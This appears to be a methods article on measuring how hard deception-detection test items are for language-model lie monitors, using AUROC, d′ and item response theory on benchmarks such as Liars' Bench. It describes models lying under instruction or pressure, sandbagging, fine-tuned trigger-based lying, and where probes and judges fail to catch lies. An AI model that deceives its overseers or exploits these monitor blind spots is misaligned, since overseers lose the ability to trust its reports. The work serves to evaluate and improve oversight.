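# Measuring the difficulty of deception detection tasks with item response theory

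## How deception monitors are tested, and what item response theory adds

A deception monitor is a method that gives a language model's transcript a score or a verdict for deception. Developers hope to use these monitors to audit models, watch them in use and investigate incidents. To choose between monitors, researchers run them on test sets of lies and honest answers and rank them by performance. Some test sets contain crude falsehoods that almost any reader could catch, while others contain lies with the same wording as an honest answer. A monitor may therefore perform well mainly because its test set is easy.

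Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models developed to address the same problem in school exams. An analyst uses a table of who got which question right to estimate each test-taker's skill and each question's difficulty together, on one scale. For deception detection, the test-takers would be monitors and the questions, called items in psychometrics, would be transcripts with known labels.

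### Kinds of monitor

The model under suspicion is the target model, and monitors differ chiefly in what they take from it.

A probe is a simple classifier that works on the target model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each word. Researchers usually run the same statements through the model under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive, then find the direction in activation space that best separates the two sets of activations. To score a new response, they average the activations over its words and project the average onto that direction to get a single number. This takes very little computation. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) puts it at one dot product per response, with no extra run of the model. A probe may also catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

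Other monitors use a second model, the judge, to assess the transcript. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro the target model's written reasoning and final answer, but removed the system prompt so that the judge could not see an instruction to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the target was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as detecting a lie. A judge can also use its own knowledge. The research group EleutherAI built a monitor in which a small judge answered the user's question before seeing the target model's reply, then assessed that reply.

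One way to check for deception is to ask the target model follow-up questions. The simplest is "Did you lie?", with the answer taken at face value. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that models did better when asked about the AI in the transcript than about themselves. Cooney and colleagues ignored the content of the answer and trained a probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". They also retested an older method, which asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie and trains a classifier on how far it leans towards yes or no on each.

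Nearly all of these methods produce a score and need a threshold above which a score counts as a lie. A common choice is the threshold that flags 1% of a model's answers to Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions that give the model no reason to lie.

### How researchers make a labelled lie

A false statement isn't a lie if the speaker believes it, so recent test sets define lying relative to belief. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a lie-detection competition held in the summer of 2026, used the now common definition that a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. A model's beliefs are whatever it consistently shows it knows, including when nothing pushes it to lie. Under this definition, hallucinations and honest mistakes don't count as lies.

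Hopkins and colleagues asked the target model a question in a neutral setting and recorded the answer. They then asked again under pressure, such as a role to play, a threat or a user with strong opinions. An answer that contradicted the neutral one became a candidate lie, and GPT-5, which had full information about the case, removed the doubtful candidates. In one setting, the target model chose a queen capture in a chess game under a plain prompt. When the prompt threatened shutdown and deletion of its weights if it played too well, it chose a bishop move instead, and it kept that choice when asked to reconsider. The group collected about 200,000 labelled examples this way across eight model families. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the labels, and researchers still disagree about what many of the remaining ones mean.

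Cooney and colleagues built their test set, *Varied Deception*, from pairs containing a lie and an honest answer to the same question. They used only trivia questions that the target model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked the model each question twice, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying. This produced about 5,000 samples from 64 system prompts of each kind. Because both answers in a pair address the same question, a monitor can't improve its score by associating certain topics with lying.

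### Liars' Bench

Much recent work uses the same benchmark, Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. Al Zami and colleagues report that it contains 72,863 responses in seven datasets, from four open-weight target models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. The target models wrote all the responses themselves. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) explain in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that the datasets differ in the model's reason for lying and in whether it lies about a fact about the world or a fact about itself.

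Five of the datasets come from the models in their ordinary state. For Llama, they look like this:

| Dataset | How the lie arises | Responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The prompt tells the model to persuade the user of something about itself that it does not believe | 267 | 167 |
| Instructed deception | The prompt encourages a false statement about the world | 5,432 | 3,045 |
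| Insider trading | The scenario encourages a false statement about the model itself | 1,080 | 423 |
| Harm-pressure choice | In a harmful context, the model picks an option that contradicts its earlier answer | 2,134 | 134 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer | 2,139 | 139 |

The other two datasets use models that researchers fine-tuned to lie. In *Gender Secret* the model knows the user's gender and denies it, and in *Soft Trigger* it answers falsely whenever a certain cue appears.

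The knowledge report shows that a lie can be hard to detect because an honest response can have the same wording. Of Llama's 139 lies there, 78 consist of exactly the sentence "I do not know the answer," and so do 112 of the honest responses. Whether that reply is a lie depends on whether the model knew the answer.

### Scores

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure given the proportions in the table. On the knowledge report, a monitor that called every response honest would be right 93.5% of the time but catch no lies. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of lies the monitor flags and the share of honest answers it passes, so a monitor that never flags anything scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

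Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing yields 0.5, perfect ranking yields 1, and a value below 0.5 means that honest answers tend to score higher than lies. Hopkins and colleagues preferred AUROC to accuracy because a monitor with a badly placed threshold may still rank transcripts well. Cadenza Labs ranked competition entries by their average AUROC across the hidden test sets.

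A deployed monitor still needs a threshold, and one with a high AUROC can perform much worse at a particular threshold. EleutherAI reports that on one of the competition's validation sets, the organisers' baseline judge had a mean AUROC of 0.961 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.821. In a starker case from Al Zami and colleagues, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.936 on Llama's knowledge report but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of Alpaca answers. They recommend reporting detection at a fixed threshold alongside AUROC. The usual measure is recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of lies the monitor catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag, say, 1% of honest answers.

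One more measure comes from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise. It is d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), the distance between a monitor's average score for lies and its average score for honest answers, in standard deviations. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Subtract a random honest answer's score from a random lie's score, and the difference has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that it is positive is the AUROC, so

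AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 1 gives Φ(0.707), or an AUROC of 0.76.

The conversion also works in reverse, which helps interpret the result for the probe that flagged nothing. Its AUROC of 0.936 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.15. If the scores for honest and deceptive answers followed bell curves of equal width, and the threshold were set on the dataset's own honest answers, the probe would catch about 43% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught none, so there is a problem that AUROC alone does not reveal: either the scores do not follow those curves, or a threshold set on ordinary instructions is wrong for hazardous questions.

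### Skill and difficulty on one scale

All these measures summarise how one monitor did on one test set. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that summary scores like these depend on both the model and the benchmark. A score of 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark, for example, does little to predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard, or how well it will do on other mathematics benchmarks.

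The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, splits the joint product into its parts. Each monitor has a skill θ and each item has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct verdict depends only on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

The chance is 50% when skill equals difficulty, 73% when skill is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

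An invented example shows why a percentage is not enough. Monitor A has a skill of 0 and monitor B a skill of 2. Test X consists of items with difficulty −1, test Y of items with difficulty 1. Their expected scores are:

| | Test X (easier) | Test Y (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 73% | 27% |
| Monitor B | 95% | 73% |

If monitor A's developers publish a result on test X and monitor B's developers publish one on test Y, both report 73%. No amount of similar data would show that B is far better, because each percentage determines only θ − b, the monitor's ability minus the test's difficulty. A strong monitor on a hard test can therefore get the same score as a weak monitor on an easy one.

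Items given to both monitors show which one is more skilled. On test X, the odds of a correct verdict are about 2.7 to 1 for monitor A and 20 to 1 for monitor B. On test Y, they are 0.37 to 1 and 2.7 to 1. B's odds are 7.4 times A's on both tests, because the difficulty cancels out of the ratio and only the gap in skill remains. An analyst can therefore compare monitors that faced different items, if enough overlap links them. The analysis uses a response matrix, a table with a row for each monitor, a column for each item and a verdict or score in each cell. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every skill and every difficulty changes no probability, and analysts usually set the average skill to zero.

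Classical test theory, an older approach in psychometrics, works with total scores. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, it suits tests in which everybody answers the same items and becomes weak, or even unusable, when they do not. If every monitor has judged every item, the Rasch model ranks the monitors in exactly the same order as their percentage scores do. It still adds the difficulty of each item, and distances between monitors that do not shrink merely because a test was easy. Richer versions let items differ in how sharply they separate good monitors from bad, or allow for lucky guesses.

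### From school exams to language models

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. In 1968, Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service and Melvin Novick set out a general framework for such models. The same year, Allan Birnbaum introduced the two- and three-parameter forms that testing agencies still use. Chen and colleagues note that most national and international assessments of schooling now rely on IRT, including the PISA surveys.

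Machine-learning researchers began using item response theory (IRT) around 2016. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work ranging from a 2016 paper on building an evaluation scale for language processing to a 2026 paper on adaptive tests for language models. Between those years, researchers used IRT to shrink large leaderboards to 1–3% of their items. Zhou and colleagues are wary of the method because its estimates depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks are included.

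In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to eight benchmarks and 192 language models. The test-takers are the language models themselves, and a "correct" response is a safe or truthful one, so the results concern how models behave, not how well anyone detects their lies. *FIBER* (2026) is closer to a test of deception monitors because its test-takers are detectors, though they detect machine-written text. The items are texts, and each response is a detector's right or wrong verdict.

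As of December 2026, no published study appears to do the same for a pool of deception monitors. The method in *FIBER* would need little formal change, but applying it to deception is harder. Researchers who assemble a set of machine-written texts can know where each one came from, whereas to label a statement a lie they must infer what the target model believed. Monitors are also scarce. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that human test data usually cover thousands of people, and even with 192 models they needed extra assumptions to stabilise their estimates. *Aletheia's Quest*, which ran for about a month, ended with 30 published entries.

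## Checking whether easy or uneven datasets distort a comparison

Published comparisons of deception monitors usually summarize each monitor by its mean AUROC over several datasets. This mean can be misleading in two ways, and an analyst can check for both before fitting any model. First, good monitors all score close to 1 on a very easy dataset, so their scores barely differ even when some monitors are better than others. Second, when monitors have different strengths, their ranking can depend on which datasets the researchers chose.

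### How a ceiling shrinks a difference

Take an invented pair of monitors whose d′ differs by 0.5 on every test set. The formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) gives these scores:

| | Weaker monitor | Stronger monitor | Difference in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set (d′ of 3.0 and 3.5) | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.010 |
| Harder set (d′ of 1.0 and 1.5) | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.095 |

The gap looks nine times larger on the harder set, though the monitors are equally far apart on both. This is the ceiling effect: AUROC is a probability and can't exceed 1, so it rises more slowly as d′ increases. An extra 0.1 of d′ adds about 0.028 to the AUROC of a monitor that is guessing, 0.022 at a d′ of 1, and only 0.003 at a d′ of 3.

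Random error in AUROC also shrinks near the ceiling, so it might seem that nothing is lost. But the error shrinks more slowly than the gap. For a test set of n₁ lies and n₀ honest answers, a common approximation to the standard error of an AUROC of A is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Here Q₁ is the chance that two random lies both outscore the same honest answer, roughly A/(2 − A), and Q₂ is the chance that one lie outscores two random honest answers, roughly 2A²/(1 + A). The gap between the two monitors is 0.010 on the easy set and 0.095 on the harder set. With 200 lies and 200 honest answers, and assuming the monitors' errors are independent, the standard errors of these gaps are 0.008 and 0.031. The gap is therefore 1.3 standard errors on the easy set and 3.1 on the harder set, so researchers would need five or six times as many easy transcripts to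 be equally sure which monitor is better.

On a single dataset, a ceiling compresses scores without changing their true order, because AUROC rises whenever d′ does. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from vision-language models. The researchers ran 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and found that the models averaged above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. They removed these questions, along with those that needed no image or had faulty answers, and kept 7,262. Across 27 models, the relative spread of scores then rose by 78%, partly because the measure divides the spread by the average score, which had fallen. The models' order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the full and filtered pools. However, the 27 models ranged from very small to among the strongest available, so most pairs were easy to rank, and closely matched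 monitors could swap places more easily.

### A real case: Iris and Notus

During *Aletheia's Quest*, the public leaderboard scored entries on two validation datasets, called Iris and Notus. Each had transcripts from three families of target model: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. EleutherAI published its own final scores next to those of the organisers' baselines. Two of the monitors are close relatives, since both rely on a judge that reads the transcript, and neither looks at the target model's activations. Their averages over the three families are:

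| Monitor | Iris, AUROC | Notus, AUROC | Iris, d′ | Notus, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 2.49 | 0.20 |
| Black-box entry | 0.966 | 0.885 | 2.58 | 1.70 |
| Gap | 0.005 | 0.329 | 0.09 | 1.50 |

Anyone who saw only the Iris column would call the two monitors equal. The obvious suspicion is that a ceiling hid the difference, and the conversion to d′ tests that. If the entry's advantage of 1.50 on Notus had carried over to Iris, its d′ there would have been about 3.99 and its AUROC 0.998. It scored 0.966. Iris had room for a much larger difference than the one that appeared, so the ceiling is at most a small part of the explanation. The two monitors catch Iris lies about equally well and Notus lies very unequally. Under the Rasch model, one monitor's advantage over another is the same on every item, and these scores do not look like that. (Whether a single skill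 can describe a pool of monitors needs a test of its own.)

Random error doesn't change this reading. EleutherAI reports 400 transcripts per dataset, and the balanced accuracies in its table are all multiples of 0.0025, as they would be if each target model had 200 lies and 200 honest answers. On that assumption, the standard error of the gap is about 0.008 on Iris and 0.019 on Notus. In d′, the gap is 0.09 ± 0.14 on Iris, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 1.50 ± 0.09 on Notus, which is very large. Both monitors judged the same transcripts, so their errors are probably positively correlated, and the true uncertainty is likely smaller than these figures.

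The conversion needs more caution. It assumes that some rescaling of the scores that preserves their order would turn those for lies and those for honest answers into bell curves of equal width. The original scores need not follow bell curves, because AUROC depends only on their order. If the widths differ, the formula still gives the distance between the averages, measured against a blend of the two widths. The result is more misleading when a dataset mixes very easy lies with impossible ones. If a monitor scores half of the lies above every honest answer and guesses on the other half, its AUROC is 0.75, which converts to a d′ of 0.95, yet no lie in the set is moderately hard for it. Notus could be such a mixture, in which case the entry's 1.70 would describe few of its lies well.

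The entry may have done so much better there because one of its judge's steps exposed lies that a plain reading misses. The judge answered the user's question itself and rewrote the target model's reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without persona or hedging. It then chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the options in opposite orders to cancel any preference for the first. This explanation is a guess, because the team did not know what the validation sets contained.

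The ceiling mattered more when the team had to choose between its own methods. By the second week, one of its submissions averaged 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus. The final white-box entry averaged 0.987 and 0.903, so nearly all the later improvement came from Notus. EleutherAI found the leaderboard less useful as scores approached the maximum. Two submissions could differ by a few thousandths and still perform very differently on a kind of deception new to both. Under the assumptions above, a leaderboard mean near 0.945 has a standard error of about 0.005, so differences that small are within the noise. The team built a much wider test set, the "gauntlet", with 6,168 transcripts from 28 sources, including secret keeping, deliberate underperformance and denials of knowledge.

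Scores on the hidden test data were lower and varied widely, which justified the worry. By the last day of the competition, the best white-box score on the validation sets had reached about 0.97, but the leading entry averaged 0.868 on the eight held-out datasets that Al Zami and colleagues could read. The best white-box score on each dataset ranged from 0.992 to 0.610, with the lowest on transcripts of *Blood on the Clocktower*, a bluffing game.

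### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

Iris, which EleutherAI called trivial, was very easy for the judges, but the organisers' five other baselines averaged between 0.50 and 0.75 on it. One of them, a probe on the target model's response to a follow-up question, scored 0.989 on Qwen's transcripts, above the baseline judge's 0.964, but 0.479 on Nemotron's, no better than guessing. The difficulty of Iris therefore depended on both the monitor and the target model.

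Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes more systematically, on ten datasets, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They started with the usual kind of probe, trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations for factual statements under honest and deceptive instructions. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the finished sentence was true.

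This generic probe averaged 0.689 over the ten datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.165. The group also trained probes with instructions for particular types of deception, such as concealment or giving in to pressure, and recorded the best one for each dataset. Five of the datasets show how wide the range was. Three are from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie.

| Dataset | Generic probe | Best targeted probe |
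|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The last row is worse than guessing by about three standard errors, so the generic probe tended to score honest answers there as more deceptive than lies. Natarajan and colleagues also trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%. That probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 or more on nine of the ten datasets, so on at least two of the three low-scoring datasets in the table, a probe trained on similar examples could separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly. The table therefore doesn't establish that lies about known facts are very hard to detect, or that lies in the convincing game are very easy.

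Those near-perfect results show that the activations contain enough information to recover the labels, but not that the probe detects deception as such. A probe can exploit anything that marks the lies in its own dataset, including traces of the prompts that produced them. The test set for AI Liar, the smallest dataset, also contains only about 11 of its 54 responses. Choosing the best of many targeted probes after seeing the results inflates their scores too, though this problem is milder.

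Other experiments found the same drop when a monitor was tested on data unlike its training data. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on Llama using one dataset at a time. It averaged 0.983 on new examples from that dataset and 0.732 on the five others, and it scored below chance in 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test set. Hopkins and colleagues found a similar result when they trained the target models themselves to answer "did you lie?" According to a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

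A dataset's difficulty depends on which monitors researchers test on it, and IRT does not remove this dependence. If an analyst fits a model to a pool of generic probes, MASK's known facts will come out as extremely hard, but they could look easy if the pool consists of probes trained on similar lies. An estimate of difficulty therefore means little without a description of the pool used.

### How the choice of datasets can reverse a ranking

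An unweighted mean counts every dataset equally, which sounds neutral. But suppose that monitor A beats monitor B by an average of g on some datasets and loses by an average of h on the rest. If the first group makes up a share w of the datasets, then A's lead on the mean is

wg − (1 − w)h,

and A ranks first only when w is greater than h/(g + h). Whoever assembles the test suite sets w, often without meaning to.

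Liars' Bench provides an extreme case. Al Zami and colleagues compared ten detectors at the same layer of Llama, several of them built from role-play. For one, they recorded the model's activations while it played deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as an archivist. The difference between the average activations for the two groups gives the direction for scoring responses. The "extended" version adds characters who deny things they know, along with honest counterparts. Another version contrasts flatterers and yes-men with blunt critics and includes no liars.

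| Detector | Mean of all five datasets | Knowledge report | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended contrast | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.896 |
| Flattery contrast | 0.770 | 0.167 | 0.921 |

The flattery contrast ranks last of the ten on the mean across all five datasets, but first when the knowledge report is excluded. The extended contrast beats it by 0.745 on the knowledge report and loses to it by about 0.025 on the other datasets. The extended contrast therefore has the higher mean whenever the knowledge report makes up more than about 3% of the suite, and here it makes up 20%.

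Neither mean is obviously the right one. An auditor may care a great deal about the lies in the knowledge report dataset. But a rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 on that dataset without reading any activations. The researchers also designed the extra characters after seeing earlier detectors fail on it, so a suite that includes it favors the extended contrast partly for that reason.

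The held-out data from *Aletheia's Quest* are nearly as sensitive. Al Zami and colleagues ran three detectors on eight datasets: a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, the extended contrast, and a combination of that contrast with a second direction meant to detect whether the model knows the answer. The combination did very badly on two datasets, scoring 0.189 on Echoblast and 0.408 on one about invented citations.

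| Detector | Mean of all eight datasets | Mean without those two |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.784 | 0.774 |
| Extended contrast | 0.705 | 0.725 |
| Combination | 0.657 | 0.777 |

The combination moves from last place to a tie for first. The right-hand column shows how much the published order depends on two datasets. It doesn't vindicate the combination, since dropping datasets because a favoured monitor fails on them would be cheating. There was also an independent reason to doubt Echoblast, because some development transcripts that supposedly came from the fine-tuned model seemed to come from the ordinary one.

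When several datasets resemble each other, an unweighted mean gives extra weight to what they share. Three of the ten held-out datasets that Cadenza Labs averaged came from AuditBench, so AuditBench made up 30% of the average's weight. Those three contain only 26, 30 and 34 lies, while two of the other datasets have 200 each. Small datasets produce noisier AUROCs, but an unweighted mean counts them as much as those from large datasets.

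The comparison also depends on whether the models were trained to lie or told to lie. Cooney and colleagues found that monitors based on activations or answer probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie, while a judge that read the target's reasoning did well on both. A suite with more trained liars will therefore tend to favour the judge.

A ceiling can also reverse the order of two monitors' mean scores, although it never reverses their order on a single dataset. In another invented example, monitor A scores 0.99 on an easy dataset and 0.70 on a hard one, while monitor B scores 0.95 and 0.75. B has the higher mean AUROC, 0.850 against 0.845. Converted to d′, A's scores are 3.29 and 0.74 and B's are 2.33 and 0.95, so A has the higher mean, 2.02 against 1.64. A's advantage on the easy dataset is small in AUROC because the scores are close to the ceiling,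 but it is large in d′. If the order changes with the scale, the data do not support a simple claim that one monitor is better.

Some researchers pool all transcripts and compute one AUROC instead of averaging across datasets. The pooled AUROC measures something different, because it also compares lies from one dataset with honest answers from another. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) shows that the two measures can differ widely. One of its constructions, adapted to monitors, has ten balanced datasets of equal size and a monitor that ranks every lie above every honest answer within each dataset, but whose scores for each dataset fall in a separate band. The mean of the ten AUROCs is 1. In the pooled data, a tenth of the pairs of a lie and an honest answer come from the same dataset. In the remaining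 pairs, the order depends on which dataset has the higher band, so the monitor is right half the time. Its pooled AUROC is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The problem also appears in real scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues examined 35 methods for estimating when a language model's answer is wrong, using 11,019 answers from four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method won on all four tasks but lost on some mixture of them. Converting each method's scores to a common rank scale within each task removed all 66 reversals, but that requires knowing which task a transcript belongs to. These methods look for mistakes rather than lies, so the rate may differ for deception monitors, though the mechanism would be the same.

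### Checks to run before fitting a model

1. List every monitor's AUROC and standard error for each dataset and each target model before averaging anything.
2. Mark the datasets on which even the weaker of two monitors scores above 0.95. There, a difference of 0.5 in d′ adds less than 0.03 to AUROC.
3. Convert the scores to d′ and compare the gap between two monitors across datasets. If the gap is steady in d′ and shrinks only in AUROC, suspect a ceiling. If it varies widely in d′ as well, the monitors probably catch different lies.
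4. Train a simple probe on part of each dataset, and try a crude rule based on wording. If either does very well where general monitors fail, find out which cue it uses before calling the dataset hard.
5. Leave out one dataset at a time, then one group of related datasets at a time. Report any change in the order and the share of the suite at which it happens.
6. Repeat the ranking with mean d′. If the monitor will score a mixture of settings on one common scale, repeat it with pooled AUROC too, using the mixture expected in practice.

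## Setting up the data so that skill is not confused with readiness to flag

To go beyond those checks and fit an IRT model, an analyst must first build a response matrix, which means deciding what counts as an item, what counts as a monitor and what to record in each cell. A poor choice of what to record can do the most damage. If the cells hold only "right" and "wrong", a monitor that flags almost everything gets nearly every lie right, and the fitted model may overstate the monitor's skill or understate the difficulty of the lies.

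### Choosing the items

The simplest item is a single labelled transcript, which any test set can supply. The alternative is a matched pair, with a lie and an honest answer from the same target model to the same question. Pairs take more work to collect, but they let an analyst distinguish a lie that is hard to detect from a topic that merely looks suspicious.

Only some existing datasets pair an honest answer with a lie to the same question. Cooney and colleagues built *Varied Deception* from such pairs, so it is ready to use. In Llama's knowledge report, at least 1,861 of the 2,000 honest answers have no matching lie. Anyone building a new test can collect pairs as Cooney and colleagues did, keeping the prompts hidden from the monitor. Collecting several honest answers and several lies per question is better, because one oddly worded answer then has less influence.

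### Choosing the respondents

"A monitor" can mean a general method, such as a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, or that method with its layer, prompt and threshold fixed. Only a fully specified monitor gives a definite verdict on each transcript, so it is the natural choice for a row in the data. But rows that differ in a single setting aren't independent. Changing a probe's threshold doesn't change how it ranks the transcripts, and probes on neighbouring layers often misclassify the same ones.

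Counting such variants as separate monitors makes the results look more certain than they are. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found that the standard errors of item parameters fall in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of distinct respondents. Repeated queries to one model reduce noise but do not raise N. Suppose a pool has 30 methods, each entered at four layers that make identical errors. Software that treats these as 120 respondents will report standard errors half as large as they should be.

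In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) ran 21 language models at four temperature settings (which control randomness), giving 84 configurations. When they held out a model for testing, they removed all its temperature variants from the data used to estimate item difficulty. Analysts of deception monitors can likewise label each row by family and keep families together when they split the data or compute errors.

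A probe trained on Llama's activations can't score Qwen's transcripts. The analyst could treat the training recipe as the monitor and give it one row across all target models, but this assumes that the recipe works equally well on each. That assumption failed in *Aletheia's Quest*, where a baseline probe did very well on Qwen's transcripts but no better than guessing on Nemotron's. A separate fit for each target model is safer, though each fit then has fewer items.

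### Why right and wrong are not enough

Each cell could hold the monitor's raw score, its verdict, or whether the verdict was correct. The raw score is worth keeping because applying any threshold to it gives a verdict, and comparing that verdict with the label gives correctness. The score can't be recovered from the verdict, and correctness without the label doesn't show whether the monitor flagged the transcript.

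A monitor that flags everything is right about every lie and wrong about every honest answer. If most monitors in a pool lean toward flagging, a Rasch model fitted to correctness will rate the lies as easy and the honest answers as hard. A pool of monitors that rarely flag would give the same transcripts the opposite ratings. The estimated difficulty then partly measures where developers set their thresholds.

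*Face identification proficiency test designed using item response theory* (Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in tests that ask whether two photographs show one person or two. People who tend to answer "different" when unsure do well on pairs that show different people, so those pairs look easy. Signal detection measures such as d′ correct for this across a whole test by combining the rate of correct detections with the rate of false alarms. They can't correct for it on a single item, because a pair showing one person contributes only to the rate of correct detections, and a pair showing two people contributes only to the rate of false alarms.

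Confidence ratings don't solve the problem either. Forensic face examiners use the extreme ends of a rating scale less often than students do, perhaps because a confident misidentification has serious consequences in their work. If an analyst treats low confidence as a sign of difficulty, many items appear harder for the examiners than for the students, who are less able.

Readiness to flag also distorts estimates of the monitors' skill. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on human lie detection, explains that when lies and truths are unequal in number, percentage correct reflects both skill and truth bias, the tendency to believe people.

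### A model for matched pairs

A model of verdicts can give readiness to flag a parameter of its own. The following version is an illustration and has not yet been fitted to deception monitors. For a monitor with skill θ and readiness t, and a pair with difficulty b and suspiciousness e:

logit P(flag the lie) = t + e + (θ − b)/2

logit P(flag the honest answer) = t + e − (θ − b)/2

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A higher t makes the monitor more likely to flag each answer, and so does a higher e, which describes how suspicious the pair looks regardless of which answer is the lie. Greater skill makes the monitor more likely to flag the lie and less likely to flag the honest answer.

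Take a monitor whose skill exceeds the pair's difficulty by 2, with e = 0. Three values of t give these probabilities:

| Readiness t | Flags the lie | Flags the honest answer | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 69% |

The rows could describe one probe at three thresholds. Its success rate on the lies alone ranges from 50% to 88%, although its skill is the same at each threshold. Even on a balanced test, its average success rate is lower at the two more extreme thresholds.

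The distortion grows when the classes are unequal. If lies make up a share p of the transcripts, raising readiness t by 1 changes the average log odds of a correct verdict by 2p − 1, while raising skill θ by 1 changes it by ½. On Llama's knowledge report, p is 0.065, so 2p − 1 is −0.87. In a model fitted only to correctness on this data, a drop of 1 in readiness would therefore look roughly like a gain of 1.7 in skill.

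In the matched-pair model, subtracting the honest answer's log odds from the lie's gives θ − b, with no t or e left in it. Averaging the two log odds gives t + e. A single lie provides just one equation, which rearranges to

logit P(flag the lie) = (t + θ/2) + (e − b/2).

The first bracket belongs to the monitor and the second to the item. More monitors make e − b/2 more precise but never separate e from b. Suppose that monitors with θ = 0 and t = 0 flag a certain lie half the time, so that e − b/2 = 0. At least three very different pairs could produce this result:

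| Suspiciousness e | Difficulty b | Flag the lie | Flag the honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 98% |

In the top row, the topic looks innocent and the monitors distinguish the two answers well. In the middle row they can't distinguish them at all, and in the bottom row they rate the honest answer as far more suspicious than the lie. We can tell which case applies only from how the monitors rate the honest answer.

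Estimating the difficulty of individual items requires pairs, but they are less important if the analyst only wants to rank monitors. When every monitor judges the same mixture of unpaired lies and honest answers, a monitor's tendency to flag the lies estimates t + θ/2 and its tendency to flag the honest answers estimates t − θ/2, each up to a constant shared by all monitors. The first estimate minus the second gives the monitor's skill relative to the others.

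### Fitting the model, and published relatives

If x is ½ for a lie and −½ for an honest answer, the two equations become one:

logit P(flag) = (t + e) + x(θ − b).

This is a logistic regression whose intercept and slope both vary by monitor and by pair. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a step-by-step tutorial on fitting signal detection models as regressions in standard software. The slope here corresponds to d′ and can be roughly converted to d′ units by dividing it by about 1.7, so the monitor in the example has a d′ of about 1.2 on that pair. The analyst also has to fix two zero points, for instance by setting average skill and average suspiciousness to zero.

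Researchers have already combined signal detection theory with IRT for other kinds of test. Some have fitted these models to recognition memory tests taken by US infantry Marines and Navy corpsmen, in which a person decides whether a word, face or object is familiar and may say "yes" too freely. Another such model has been applied to a true–false algebra exam. In that model, the difficulty and guessing parameters of ordinary IRT both reflect an item's bias towards one answer, much like e in the pair model. *Fused SDT/IRT Models for Mixed-Format Exams* (DeCarlo, 2024) uses a signal detection model for multiple-choice questions and an IRT model for open-ended ones, joined through the probability that the examinee knows the answer.

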